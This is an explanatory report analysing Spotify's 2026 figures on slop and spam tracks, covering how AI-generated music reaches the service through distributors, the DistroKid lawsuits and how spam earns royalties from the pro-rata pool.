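# Spotify's removal of 50 million slop and spam tracks from its recommendations

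## What Spotify announced and what its figures count

Spotify is a Swedish company that runs the world's most popular subscription service for streaming audio, with 761 million users. On 20 October 2026 it published *Prioritizing Human Artistry*, a statement about its work against what it calls "slop and spam", which is music that people upload in bulk, often with the help of AI, to collect royalties or attention. Spotify said it had taken more than 50 million such tracks out of its recommendations and had removed more than 75 million tracks from the service.

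Spotify stopped recommending the 50 million tracks, but many of them may still be on the service. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that Spotify hadn't necessarily deleted them, and Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, wrote that the company had not deleted them all. Listeners can presumably still find and play the remaining tracks by searching for them by name.

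Spotify found that the tracks people skipped, ignored or said they didn't want to hear were consistently ones it had identified as slop or spam, according to company statements quoted in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026). Some of this pattern comes from the method. Spotify uses listener engagement and feedback, among other signals, to identify slop and spam, so a track that everyone skips is more likely to get the label. Spotify also said that it had updated its recommendation system several times in six months to recommend more music by human artists, as *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) reported. The editors who compile its playlists also leave out slop and spam.

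### Slop, spam and AI-generated tracks

Spotify has not published a precise definition of "slop". The word usually means low-effort content produced in large volumes, often with AI, but Spotify's usage varies. When it announced its spam filter in September 2025, it listed mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks together with "other forms of slop", treating spam tactics as a type of slop. In August 2026 it wrote of "spam, slop, or low-effort content", as if these were separate things. *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen* (Schlinger, 2026) quotes the German version of the October statement, which refers to "Spam-Tracks und minderwertige KI-Tracks" (spam tracks and low-quality AI tracks). In that wording, slop is always AI music, while spam may or may not be.

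Spam is more clearly defined, as tracks uploaded to exploit the service. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* reports that the filter targets accounts that upload en masse, upload the same recording many times with altered metadata (the title, artist name and other data attached to a file), manipulate metadata to appear in searches, or upload tracks of just over 30 seconds, the length at which a play begins to earn money.

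None of these tricks needs AI. Spotify says it has invested in fighting spam for a decade, since before today's song generators existed. AI has made them easier because a spammer no longer has to find or record the music.

Tracks also differ, separately, in how much AI went into them. In a fully AI-generated track, all the vocals and instruments come from a generator such as Suno or Udio, which turns a written prompt into a finished song. In an AI-assisted track, AI made or altered some parts and people made the rest. For example, a singer might write and record a song and use a generator for the drums. Spotify has called the use of AI in music "a spectrum, not a binary", and it does not prohibit any amount of AI use in itself. Tubefilter (2026) noted that people may upload tracks they made with outside generators and earn money from them.

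A count of slop and spam can therefore include music made without AI and omit music made entirely with it. Someone who delivers one piano recording forty times under forty titles is spamming, even if they used no AI. A single song made with Suno by someone who openly credits the tool is fully AI-generated but hard to call spam, and whether it's slop depends on a definition that Spotify hasn't given.

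### Exclusion from recommendations and removal from the platform

Recommendations are the music that Spotify picks for people. Houghton names two of its personalised playlists, Discover Weekly and Release Radar, and the playlists that its editors put together. When Spotify excludes a track from recommendations, it takes the track out of all these, but people can still play it on the service, unlike a track that Spotify has removed from the platform.

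According to Tubefilter, Sam Duboff, who heads Spotify's marketing and policy for artists, said in July 2026 that the company tags slop, spam and low-effort tracks and drops them from recommendations. "If it's egregious spam, we remove them from the service overall," he said. Spotify gave a similar ground for removal in its October statement, "serious or repeated violations of our rules". It hasn't said how it decides that spam is egregious.

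Excluding a track from recommendations is milder than removing it, which is useful when Spotify is unsure about the track. Spotify wrote in September 2025 that it wanted to avoid penalising the wrong uploaders and would introduce the filter conservatively. If it excludes an honest musician's track by mistake, her fans can still find it, which they couldn't do if Spotify had removed it. Relix's *Spotify Targets AI “Slop” and Embraces AI Music in New Policy* reported at the time that tracks caught by the filter would stay on the platform. The filter therefore did what Spotify had said it would do, and the October news shouldn't be read as a retreat from deletion, although Spotify had not forecast the scale.

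### From the spam filter to the October update

Spotify announced the filter on 25 September 2025, in *Spotify Strengthens AI Protections for Artists, Songwriters, and Producers*. It said that its music payouts, which grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, attract people who want a share without an audience. The filter was to find uploaders and tracks that use spam tactics, tag them and stop recommending them. In the same announcement, Spotify tightened its rules against cloning an artist's voice without permission and backed an industry standard for song credits that disclose the use of AI. It also wrote that it treats all music equally, "regardless of the tools used to make it".

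Over the following year, Spotify worked on tools and labels concerning artists' identities. In March 2026, it began a limited test of Artist Profile Protection, which lets musicians approve or refuse releases before they appear under their names. In April, it introduced a "Verified" badge for human artists. On 11 August, it announced the AI Persona label for artist profiles whose public identity appears to be AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). By default, Spotify leaves music from these profiles out of its recommendations.

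The persona policy and the spam filter both lead to exclusion from recommendations, but the persona label concerns who the artist appears to be. Spotify said it is no judgement on how the music was made. The policy doesn't cover a real singer who releases fully AI-generated songs under her own name and face, but it can exclude an invented singer with a photorealistic AI-generated face even if none of her tracks are spam. Still, Spotify was somewhat less neutral in the August announcement than it had been the year before. It said its programming aims to elevate "authentic artists building careers in music", and the phrase about human artistry in the October title continues that emphasis.

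The October statement summarized all this in a one-year report. Besides the track counts, Spotify reported more than 300,000 verified artists and said it had put the AI Persona label on thousands of profiles, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). Spotify also promised Artist Profile Protection to every artist by the end of the year. *Spotify Opens Artist Profile Protection to All Artists* (Houghton, 2026) reported the general opening on 17 November, ahead of that deadline.

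### Where the 75 million comes from

The removal figure is over a year old. Spotify first gave it in the September 2025 announcement, saying it had removed over 75 million "spammy tracks" in "the past 12 months alone". That covers roughly September 2024 to September 2025, before the new filter was in use.

In April 2026, *Spotify unleashes new feature to tackle surge of AI-generated music* (Bushey, 2026) repeated the figure, again for the past 12 months. Although this literally means April 2025 to April 2026, the article probably drew on the September 2025 announcement. It also quotes as current a remark about vocal deepfakes that matches that announcement word for word, apart from the spelling.

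Duboff mentioned the figure in July, and the outlets that reported his remarks disagreed about the period it covered. TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) places all the removals in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026) says Spotify "has now removed" the tracks, which reads like a new total. Tubefilter reported that Duboff was speaking of a 12-month period, which matches Spotify's original announcement. In early August, Hypebot's *Good News! Spotify Removed 75 Million AI-Generated Slop Music Tracks* (2026) presented the number as news, more than ten months after Spotify had published it.

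The October statement repeated the figure of "more than 75 million" but, as EconoTimes noticed, gave no period for it. Houghton's October article gave two different periods for the removals, "in the last year" in one sentence and "earlier this year" in another.

Spotify's October figure may be the old count repeated, a new twelve-month count that came to the same round number, or a running total. A running total should have grown, though. Seventy-five million tracks a year is about 205,000 a day, and at that pace the total would have passed 150 million in the thirteen months after September 2025. Spotify would probably have reported the larger number. Removals may have slowed once the filter offered a milder option, but the simplest reading is that Spotify reused the 2025 figure. Unless Spotify says what period the 75 million covers, the figure can't be used to measure what it did in 2026.

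### How the press reported the figures

Most of the confusion is in the headlines. *Spotify Removes Over 50 Million AI 'Slop and Spam' Tracks* (River, 2026) doesn't mention recommendations in its title, so excluding tracks from them reads as deleting the tracks. McNeal's headline said Spotify wiped tens of millions of fake tracks, although the article correctly distinguishes exclusion from removal. Paul led with the 75 million and described the 50 million as "additional", which assumes that no track belongs to both counts.

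The more common mistake was to describe every track as AI-generated. ROMBO Magazine's *Spotify Cut 50 Million AI Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) calls the 50 million "AI-generated tracks" without qualification. Schlinger's headline also refers to 50 million AI tracks, although the article quotes Spotify's more careful wording. El Khyat (2026), in *Spotify is tired of AI music spam*, describes tracks "identified as AI-generated slop or spam", where "AI-generated" could apply to only the slop or to both the slop and the spam.

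Some reports have also attributed all 75 million tracks to AI. França (2026), *Spotify faz faxina e apaga mais de 75 milhões de músicas falsas*, told Brazilian readers in its headline that AI had made all the songs Spotify deleted, and in its summary that the songs had broken the rules against spam. The attribution to AI dates back to the first reports in 2025, when MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform* described all 75 million as "AI-created". Spotify called them "spammy tracks". It mentioned the explosion of generative AI tools during the period but did not attribute every track to them.

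Spotify is partly to blame if people conclude that the spam is AI music, because it reported the spam count in a statement about human artistry, alongside news of its AI Persona labels. It could have settled the matter by publishing the split between AI music and other spam.

Outlets also gave different periods for the 50 million. McNeal wrote "over the last year". Houghton, El Khyat and ROMBO Magazine wrote "this year", EconoTimes wrote "in 2026", and Schlinger, who stays close to Spotify's German text, wrote "allein in diesem Jahr" (this year alone). The calendar year is clearly better supported. The difference matters a little because Spotify planned to start the filter in the autumn of 2025, and only a twelve-month count would include its first weeks. If the count covers only 2026, Spotify excluded about 170,000 tracks a day. Some of these may be older uploads, since a filter working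 through the existing catalogue can flag in 2026 a track uploaded in 2021.

### What Spotify has not disclosed

Spotify has not published what share of the 50 million tracks is AI-generated. It must have some idea, since it uses several outside tools that detect AI-generated audio. Even a rough breakdown into probably AI-generated, probably not and uncertain would show whether the filter mostly catches AI-generated tracks or older kinds of spam.

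Spotify also hasn't explained how the two counts overlap, which depends on the unstated period that the 75 million covers. If Spotify removed all 75 million tracks by September 2025, none of them can be among the tracks it excluded from recommendations in 2026, unless an uploader delivered the same recording again. Paul's "additional" would then be right, and adding the figures would give 125 million tracks over about two years, though the sum would combine two different measures. If the October total includes removals from 2026, Spotify could have excluded a track from recommendations in February and removed it from the service in June. The sum would count that track twice, and "additional" might be wrong.

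Spotify also did not say how many streams the tracks had. This may be the most important gap, because tracks can sit on Spotify for years with hardly a play. Excluding the 50 million changed little if they had almost no listeners, but if they had been filling places in Discover Weekly, it freed those places for other musicians. Spotify's mention of skipped tracks implies that some of them did reach people. But Schlinger reports the company's claim that tracks which are very probably AI-generated miss the 1,000-stream minimum for royalties ten times as often as others, which suggests that much of this music has a small audience.

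Spotify also hasn't published an error rate or any data from which to estimate one. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) quotes the company's admission that AI detection "has limitations" and will get harder as the generators improve. Spotify combines many signals for this reason, but combining them doesn't guarantee accuracy. A false positive here is a legitimate track that Spotify wrongly flags as spam or a human-made one that it wrongly flags as AI-generated. Even a good filter would produce many among 50 million exclusions. For illustration, if one exclusion in a hundred were a mistake, 500,000 tracks would have lost their recommendations; at one in a thousand, it would be 50,000.

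### Why the figures give no reliable share of the catalogue

In the company description attached to its press releases, Spotify says its catalogue has "over 100 million tracks". By that figure, the 50 million tracks removed from recommendations would be about half of the catalogue, which is a surprisingly large share.

Other track counts are larger, which makes the 50 million tracks a smaller share of the total. A dataset from July 2025 has 256 million entries and 185 million unique recordings, though both figures are unconfirmed. According to an article in the news feed of the crypto exchange MEXC, the music data firm Luminate follows more than 200 million tracks worldwide.

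| Size of catalogue | What the number counts | 50 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Spotify's official minimum | 50% |
| 185 million | Unique recordings, July 2025 dataset (unconfirmed) | 27% |
| 200 million | Tracks Luminate follows worldwide, beyond Spotify alone | 25% |
| 256 million | Entries, July 2025 dataset (unconfirmed) | 20% |

Estimates of the share of the catalogue range from a fifth to a half, and none of the rows is very reliable. Spotify's official figure, "over 100 million", is a minimum that has hardly changed. MusicRadar was already putting the catalogue at around 100 million in September 2025. Spotify was still using its figure in 2026, after months in which, by its own account, AI had made mass uploading easier, so an actual count would have changed. Spotify also hasn't said whether the figure includes the tracks it excludes from recommendations.

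The dataset may list the same recording as a single, on an album and again on a compilation, and it has 71 million more entries than unique recordings. Spam contains many duplicates. If Spotify counts a recording uploaded forty times as forty tracks, comparing the 50 million with unique recordings overstates the excluded share, and comparing them with entries is fairer. The dataset also stops in July 2025, while Spotify counted its exclusions in 2026, so an unknown portion of the 50 million arrived too late to be included. At the extreme, if all 50 million were new and nothing else had changed, the catalogue would have grown to 306 million entries and the excluded share would fall to 16%. Spotify may also have removed some of the 50 million from the catalogue since excluding them from recommendations.

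Comparisons with the 75 million are even worse. BetaNews' *Spotify removes 75 million spam tracks and introduces stronger AI rules* described the removals as "nearly matching" the entire catalogue, but 75 million is only three quarters of Spotify's 100 million tracks, and the removed tracks are no longer in the catalogue. Adding them back would make them 43% of 175 million, but only if they had all been on the service at the same time. The removals accumulated over a year, while the catalogue is a count on a given day. If a spammer uploads the same batch of songs twice and Spotify removes it both times, each song counts as two removals without making the catalogue any bigger.

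## How mass-produced tracks reach Spotify

Spotify accepts music only from approved distributors, companies that deliver artists' recordings to streaming services and pass the royalties back to the artists. Someone who wants to put a thousand AI songs on Spotify therefore needs a generator to make them and a distributor to deliver them. Either the company that runs the generator or the distributor could stop the songs before they reach Spotify.

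### From generator to distributor to Spotify

A subscription to Suno or Udio, two AI music generators, costs about $100 a year and yields roughly 500 songs a month, or less than two cents a song, according to the University of Chicago study *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026). Each song takes about a minute to generate. The companies behind the generators make money when people generate music, so they have little reason to limit it.

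The uploader then opens an account with a distributor, adds a title, artist name and cover art to each song, and chooses which services should receive it. The distributor formats the audio and is supposed to check for copyright violations and duplicates. Each distributor decides whether to accept AI music. Wu and colleagues read the policies of 11 distributors and found that the only AI rule all 11 shared was a ban on using AI to impersonate existing musicians.

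That rule is hard to enforce if the distributor doesn't know who is uploading. TIME's *AI slop is threatening musicians* (2026) reports that AI-generated songs have appeared on the artist pages of SOPHIE, an electronic music producer who died in 2021, and of the defunct 1990s band Uncle Tupelo.

Spotify is the last to check a track. It reportedly compares audio fingerprints to catch recordings it already has, and it has also used its spam filter since autumn 2025. But Spotify allows AI music, so a new, fully AI-generated song with accurate metadata breaks no rule when it arrives.

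### How many tracks arrive each day

The usual figure for uploads to Spotify, 100,000 tracks a day, comes from remarks that Spotify's Sam Duboff made on a visit to Australia. Bandwagon's *Spotify removes over 75 million AI-generated spam tracks* reported that Spotify receives around 100,000 new songs a day and that a growing number involve AI. TechCentral.ie gave the same total. TechSpot wrote instead that bots upload the 100,000 songs, but included no quotation to support this. That is almost certainly a mistake, because if 100,000 is the total, it would leave no uploads from human musicians.

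The figure of 100,000 tracks a day is also old enough to raise doubts. Hypebot's *New music uploads jump 66% in 18 months to 100,000 tracks* (2022) gave it for streaming platforms in general, before Suno and Udio had taken off. It was too high for Spotify even then. Glenn Peoples of Billboard found that about 49,000 tracks a day had reached Spotify that year, according to Hypebot's *OOPS! 100,000 tracks a day are NOT uploaded to Spotify*.

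Court filings about DistroKid, the largest distributor for independent musicians, provide better evidence of the current volume. Houghton (2026), in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*, reports that DistroKid delivered nearly 12 million tracks to one major streaming service in six months, more than half of everything the service received. That is about 66,000 tracks a day from DistroKid alone, so the service received between 66,000 and 131,000 a day in total. In Houghton's account, the filings don't name the service, but a total of 100,000 a day would fit this range.

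Music Business Worldwide's *The AI Music Streaming Flood* (2026) gives a higher figure of 170,000 tracks a day. This may come from data reported by Deezer, a French streaming service. In April 2026, Deezer reported receiving nearly 75,000 AI tracks a day, which were 44% of its uploads, implying a total of about 170,000. Most distributors deliver the same music to several services, so Spotify's intake shouldn't be far below Deezer's.

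Spotify's upload figure is also hard to reconcile with its removals. Uploads of 100,000 tracks a day come to 36.5 million a year, yet Spotify said it had removed over 75 million in twelve months. Either most of the removed tracks had arrived in earlier years, or the daily figure excludes tracks that Spotify turned away. The figure is therefore safer to treat as a rough minimum.

### The growth of AI releases

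To measure how much new music is AI-generated, Wu and colleagues began with a July 2025 list of Spotify's tracks, which has 256 million entries and 185 million unique recordings. Anna's Archive, an activist group, released the list in December 2025 and claimed it covered 99% of the catalogue as of that July. The researchers removed duplicates using the ISRC, a code that identifies each recording. They also crawled Spotify's recommendations, but nearly all the tracks they found were already on the list. About 53 million of the combined tracks had come out since January 2024.

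The list doesn't show which tracks are AI-generated, and testing the audio would have meant downloading it, probably in breach of copyright. The researchers instead used labels from Deezer, which runs its own detector and publicly marks albums that contain AI music. For each Spotify track released since January 2024, they searched Deezer for a counterpart by comparing details such as titles, artist names, release years and durations. They matched 40.7 million of these tracks, about 77%. When they checked 1,000 albums by hand, 99.6% of the matches were correct.

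The labels are less reliable than the matching. Deezer marks a whole album as AI if any track on it is, so the study counts every song on a human album with one AI track as AI-generated. The researchers looked at several well-known AI acts, including the Velvet Sundown, and found that none mixed AI-generated and human-made songs, but these acts are weak evidence about singers who try Suno for one track.

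Other errors make the count too low. Deezer's detector is designed to find fully AI-generated tracks, so most AI-assisted music counts as human-made, and people can evade detection by altering the audio. The detector also missed the songs that the researchers made with two free generators, DiffRhythm and ACE-Step. This gap is probably small, because a separate detector identified only 0.4% of 10,000 sampled tracks that Deezer had not marked as AI as songs of this kind. More importantly, the list can't include tracks that Spotify had already removed. Most of the unmatched tracks came from countries where Deezer isn't available, such as India and Russia, so the results mainly describe Western music.

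Even so, these errors are too small to explain the growth. In January 2024, under 1% of weekly releases were AI-generated. In the week of 3 November 2025, the last full week in the data, the researchers counted 202,046 AI tracks, 238,646 human tracks and 60,022 that they couldn't classify. AI tracks therefore made up between 40% and 52% of that week's releases, depending on how many of the unclassified tracks were AI-generated. They were only 5.1% of the whole catalogue, because most of it is older than the generators.

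A list that stops in July 2025 can't contain half a million releases from one week in November, and the crawl can't have supplied them, because only about 97,000 of its tracks were newer than July. So the list probably runs later than Anna's Archive said. If its coverage of the last months is incomplete, the final percentages could be somewhat too high or too low.

A small group of uploaders is behind much of the increase. Wu and colleagues call an AI artist a "slop artist" if they release at least 30 tracks a month, regardless of quality. Human musicians released about one a month on average. Slop artists make up only 2.7% of AI artists, but by October 2025 they were releasing more than half of all AI tracks. One artist profile had over 60,000 tracks.

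### An experiment with 88 AI tracks

All of these tracks got past a distributor. To see how, the researchers uploaded AI music in November and December 2025. They generated 88 songs, half of them instrumental, with Suno, Udio, DiffRhythm and ACE-Step, and also used AI for the lyrics and cover art. They invented a different artist for each of 11 distributors and sent each distributor eight songs as singles.

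| Distributor | Price | Cut of royalties | Allowed AI music | Identified as AI | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD Baby | $9.99 per track | 9% | No | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Horus Music | $23.03 a year | 0% | No | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Offstep | $18.00 a year | 0% | No | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Soundrop | $4.99 per track | 15% | No | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| TuneCore | $22.99 a year | 0% | No | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
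| Amuse | $23.99 a year | 0% | Yes | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| DistroKid | $24.99 a year | 0% | Yes | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Ditto | $19.00 a year | 0% | Yes | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Landr | $23.99 a year | 0% | Yes | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| RouteNote | Free | 15% | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| UnitedMasters | $19.99 a year | 0% | Yes | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The distributors approved 73 songs and rejected 15. Four of the five distributors that prohibited AI music approved every song. The fifth, Horus, rejected seven, while RouteNote, which allowed AI music, rejected all eight. Both said only that the songs didn't meet their requirements, and neither marked them as AI-generated, so Horus may not have been enforcing its ban either.

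CD Baby and Offstep say that people review every submission, but their reviewers didn't identify any of the songs as AI-generated. Amuse and Landr identified some but approved them anyway because they allow AI music. None of the distributors that ban AI music detected any of the songs. Ditto works with the same commercial detection service as Amuse but identified none of its eight songs.

Spotify accepted all 73 songs that the distributors approved, as its rules allow. The researchers checked whether the songs appeared on the service but not whether the spam filter tagged them, so the result doesn't show whether Spotify would have recommended them.

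The experiment also didn't test mass uploading. The researchers sent each distributor at most two songs a day, to avoid triggering limits on rapid uploads, and left out distributors that require proof of identity. They showed that a single AI track gets through easily. The profile with 60,000 tracks is better evidence about bulk uploads, which in that case either got past a distributor's limits or faced none.

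### Why annual fees favour volume

Eight of the 11 distributors charge a flat annual fee. DistroKid charges $24.99, which is about $2 a song for a musician who releases 12 songs a year and less than half a cent a song for someone who uploads 6,000, the most that a Suno subscription allows in a year. Including the Suno subscription, each of those 6,000 songs costs about two cents to make and deliver.

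Once the uploader has paid the fee, uploading another song costs nothing, so it is worth doing even if the song will almost certainly find no listeners. Large catalogues also help people who use bots to play songs. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, fraudsters used to play a few songs over and over, but millions of streams for an unknown song look suspicious. They now use AI to make millions of songs and play each one only a few thousand times.

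DistroKid draws the opposite conclusion from its flat fee. In a court filing of 4 December 2026, it argued that it has no reason to welcome bad actors because it earns nothing extra when a customer uploads more (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). It's true that DistroKid earns nothing extra from more uploads on a single account. But the flat fee also gives the customer no reason to limit uploads, and a spammer who opens ten accounts pays DistroKid ten fees.

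### The court cases about DistroKid

DistroKid was responding to Universal Music Group, the largest record company, which sued it in federal court in Delaware on 15 September 2026 (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music Group verklagt DistroKid*). In its complaint, Universal called DistroKid a copyright-infringing "AI-slop pipeline" (Law360, *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*).

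According to Boles, Universal accuses DistroKid of continuing to distribute unauthorised sped-up or slowed-down versions of Universal's recordings, and of presenting itself as an ally against slop while flooding the services with it. The complaint lists 1,000 recordings, for which the maximum statutory damages would be $150 million. Universal says the case isn't about clearly labelled AI music. The copyright claim hardly depends on AI, since anyone can speed up a song without it.

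In its motion to dismiss, DistroKid says that among tens of millions of recordings, Universal found only five instances in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that streaming services hadn't flagged. It also says the same objections apply to Universal's own distributors, including CD Baby and Soundrop. The Chicago experiment gives this some support, because both companies prohibited AI music but approved all eight songs. Universal's reply is due on 15 January 2027.

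In a second filing, in October, Universal and Sony sought to make DistroKid hand over data, as Nehrkorn (2026) reported in *Universal und Sony wollen DistroKid zur Herausgabe von KI-Daten zwingen*. The filing was a motion in the two companies' existing case against Suno, in federal court in Manhattan. DistroKid is a third party in that case, although Hypebot's headline said the labels were suing it. The labels want to know how many tracks DistroKid's detection software analysed each month, how many it flagged as AI-generated and what those tracks earned. They hope to show that Suno's output harms the market for human music, which would weaken Suno's defence that it made fair use of their recordings.

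If DistroKid has to publish these numbers, they would be the best available measure of AI music heading to Spotify. For now there are only small samples. Boles cites a Streaming Integrity Initiative report on 1,551 AI-made tracks that people submitted to its charts in early 2026. DistroKid delivered 75.8% of them. The company says it delivers about 40% of all new music, so AI tracks seem to be overrepresented among its uploads, although people who submit tracks to charts may not be typical.

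Distributors have not moved towards more bans since the experiment. By June 2026 CD Baby and Horus had both begun to allow AI music. Smith (2026) reported in October, in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*, that DistroKid had started removing certain tracks after Universal sued. The number removed is unclear. ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026) says the company confirmed removing "a small number of recordings", while Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*, describes an aggressive purge that caught artists who say they did nothing wrong. One affected musician, Josh Sahunta of Nashville, had his royalties frozen and got no explanation of what he had allegedly infringed.

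### What fees, caps and identity checks would cost small artists

Wu and colleagues suggest that distributors make bulk uploading more expensive, by charging per track, raising fees in general or charging heavy uploaders more, or that they limit how many tracks each musician can upload. The effect on small artists would differ greatly between these proposals. The table compares a musician who releases 12 tracks a year with a spammer who uploads 6,000. It uses current prices where they exist and leaves out the distributor's cut of royalties. The cap and the 50-track allowance are illustrative figures.

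| Pricing | 12 tracks a year | 6,000 tracks a year |
|---|---|---|
| DistroKid's annual fee | $25 | $25 |
| The same fee, doubled | $50 | $50 |
| $4.99 per track (Soundrop) | $60 | $29,940 |
| $9.99 per track (CD Baby) | $120 | $59,940 |
| Annual fee, at most 30 tracks a month per account | $25 | $425, with 17 accounts |
| Annual fee for 50 tracks, then $4.99 each | $25 | $29,715, or $2,999 with 120 accounts |

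Doubling the annual fee is the worst option because it would cost the musician an extra $2 a song and the spammer less than half a cent.

A charge for every track would hurt spammers most. By the study's estimate, fewer than 2% of AI tracks earned $10 or more in the first five months of 2026, so someone who paid $4.99 each for thousands of songs would lose money on nearly all of them. The charge would be less effective against people who use bots, because a few thousand artificial streams could earn it back. The musician with 12 tracks would pay more than twice as much as now at Soundrop's price, and almost five times as much at CD Baby's. Soundrop would cost no more than DistroKid only for someone who releases five or fewer songs a year, not counting the 15% cut.

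Caps and higher prices for heavy users would cost the typical musician nothing. A cap of 30 tracks a month would be far above the average of one that human artists release. Distributors would need to grant exceptions for artists uploading a back catalogue of, say, 200 recordings and for small labels that release music for many artists from one account. A larger weakness is that spammers can open more accounts. Spreading 6,000 songs across 17 DistroKid accounts would raise the cost of making and delivering them from about two cents a song to only nine.

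Caps therefore depend on identity checks, which make extra accounts harder to open. Only three of the 18 distributors on the list the researchers used require these checks. The researchers found many AI slop producers on Reddit who say they avoid those three for fear of copyright claims or legal trouble. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests the checks deter at least some spammers.

An identity check might take a small artist a few minutes and perhaps require a small fee. It would be harder on musicians who lack suitable documents, or who have good reason to stay anonymous and would have to trust the distributor with their legal name. It also would not prevent every impersonation, because someone with a valid passport could still enter SOPHIE as the artist name unless the distributor also checked that they had the right to use it.

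## How spam tracks earn royalties

Each month, Spotify divides a royalty pool among rightsholders, the people and companies that own the music, according to their shares of all streams, rather than paying a fixed price per play. A spammer who gets thousands of tracks past a distributor still needs people or bots to play them. Any royalties those tracks earn reduce what other rightsholders receive.

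### The royalty pool

The calculation for each rightsholder is:

payout = royalty pool × (the rightsholder's streams ÷ all streams)

The pro-rata rule, as economists call it, divides a royalty pool in proportion to streams. The pool comes from subscriptions and advertising, and streaming services pass on an estimated 65 to 70% of their revenue, according to *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025). Extra streams from existing listeners don't enlarge the pool, so they reduce the value of each stream.

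Suppose that the pool is $3,000 and that two musicians have a million streams between them. A spammer then adds 50,000.

| | Streams | Payout without spam | Payout with spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musician A | 600,000 | $1,800 | $1,714 |
| Musician B | 400,000 | $1,200 | $1,143 |
| Spammer | 50,000 | – | $143 |

Both musicians lose 4.8% of their income, although neither has lost a listener. But if people play the spam instead of Musician A's songs, A has 550,000 streams and earns $1,650, B still earns $1,200, and the spammer gets the $150 that A lost. Spam in a recommended playlist can therefore cost the musicians it replaces a lot of money, while bots take a small share of every musician's income.

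### The 30-second rule and the 1,000-stream minimum

Spotify counts a play as a stream after 30 seconds, so a 31-second track earns as much per play as a five-minute song. Playing 31-second rain recordings for eight hours generates about 929 streams, compared with 160 for three-minute songs. In late 2023 Spotify announced that it would treat noise recordings differently from music when calculating royalties.

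The same overhaul introduced a rule that a track must reach 1,000 streams within 12 months to earn anything. The rule still applies. Wu and colleagues described it as current in June 2026, and Spotify cited it again in October. As Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero write the formula, a track below the minimum counts as having zero streams, so the money goes to the tracks that reach it.

Spotify applies the minimum to each track, not to the uploader's total. Someone with 6,000 tracks that each get 900 streams has 5.4 million streams and earns nothing. A spammer who uses bots can direct the same 5.4 million streams to 5,400 tracks, so that each gets 1,000 and every stream counts toward royalties. The minimum therefore hinders spammers who depend on real listeners much more than those who use bots.

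The 1,000-play payment threshold also affects many honest musicians. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of human-made tracks released since January 2024 had never reached 1,000 plays, compared with 93% of AI tracks. The *Digital Music Plan* (2026) from IMPALA, the European association of independent music companies, lists payment thresholds among the problems with musicians' pay.

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero object that the minimum doesn't account for how much a musician matters to individual fans. In their example, two people listen only to one artist and play her 400 times each. She earns nothing, and if she leaves the service, they may leave too. They suggest applying a minimum to each listener's plays of an artist instead. That would help musicians with a few devoted fans, but it would also be easy for bots to meet, since they can play the same artist as many times as needed.

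### Real listeners and artificial streams

Some spammers earn royalties from real listeners by uploading a great many tracks and hoping that a few people find each one through recommendations or search. Removing the tracks from recommendations eliminates most of this income, because hardly anyone looks for them by name. Misleading titles can still attract some listeners through search.

Some spammers use artificial streams, which come from bots or from people paid to play tracks. Bots can play a track directly, so excluding it from recommendations does little to stop them. When Spotify announced its filter in 2025, it said the system would "help prevent spammers from generating royalties". This is plausible for tracks that depend on real listeners, but Spotify didn't say it would stop paying for streams of the excluded tracks.

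The exception is people who buy artificial streams to make a track look popular, hoping real listeners will follow. If they are counting on Spotify to recommend the track, excluding it from recommendations defeats their plan.

It isn't clear which source of income is larger on Spotify. Deezer classifies 85% of streams of AI tracks on its service as fraudulent. If the share on Spotify is similar, excluding spam tracks from recommendations would not affect most of their royalties.

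### What 6,000 AI tracks cost and earn

Wu and colleagues estimate that generating and distributing 6,000 tracks costs about $126 a year. They also estimate that a track with 6,000 plays a month earns about $200 a year. At 72,000 plays a year, that implies a rate of about $2.80 per 1,000 streams.

At this rate, about 45,000 streams recover the cost. Forty-five tracks that each just reach the 1,000-stream minimum would be enough, which is less than 1% of the 6,000 tracks. A single track with 6,000 plays a month would recover the cost in seven and a half months.

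To see how often AI tracks get that far, the researchers collected play counts from January to May 2026.

| Plays in the five months | AI tracks | Human-made tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 92.7% | 67.5% |
| At least 1,000 | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| At least 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

They then estimated each track's royalties from its share of all plays. AI music received about 0.3% of Spotify's payouts, or roughly $13.4 million over the five months, although it made up at least 40% of new releases by November 2025. Only 7.15% of AI tracks passed the threshold for payment, and 76.5% of those earned less than $10, while 1,632 tracks earned more than $1,000 each.

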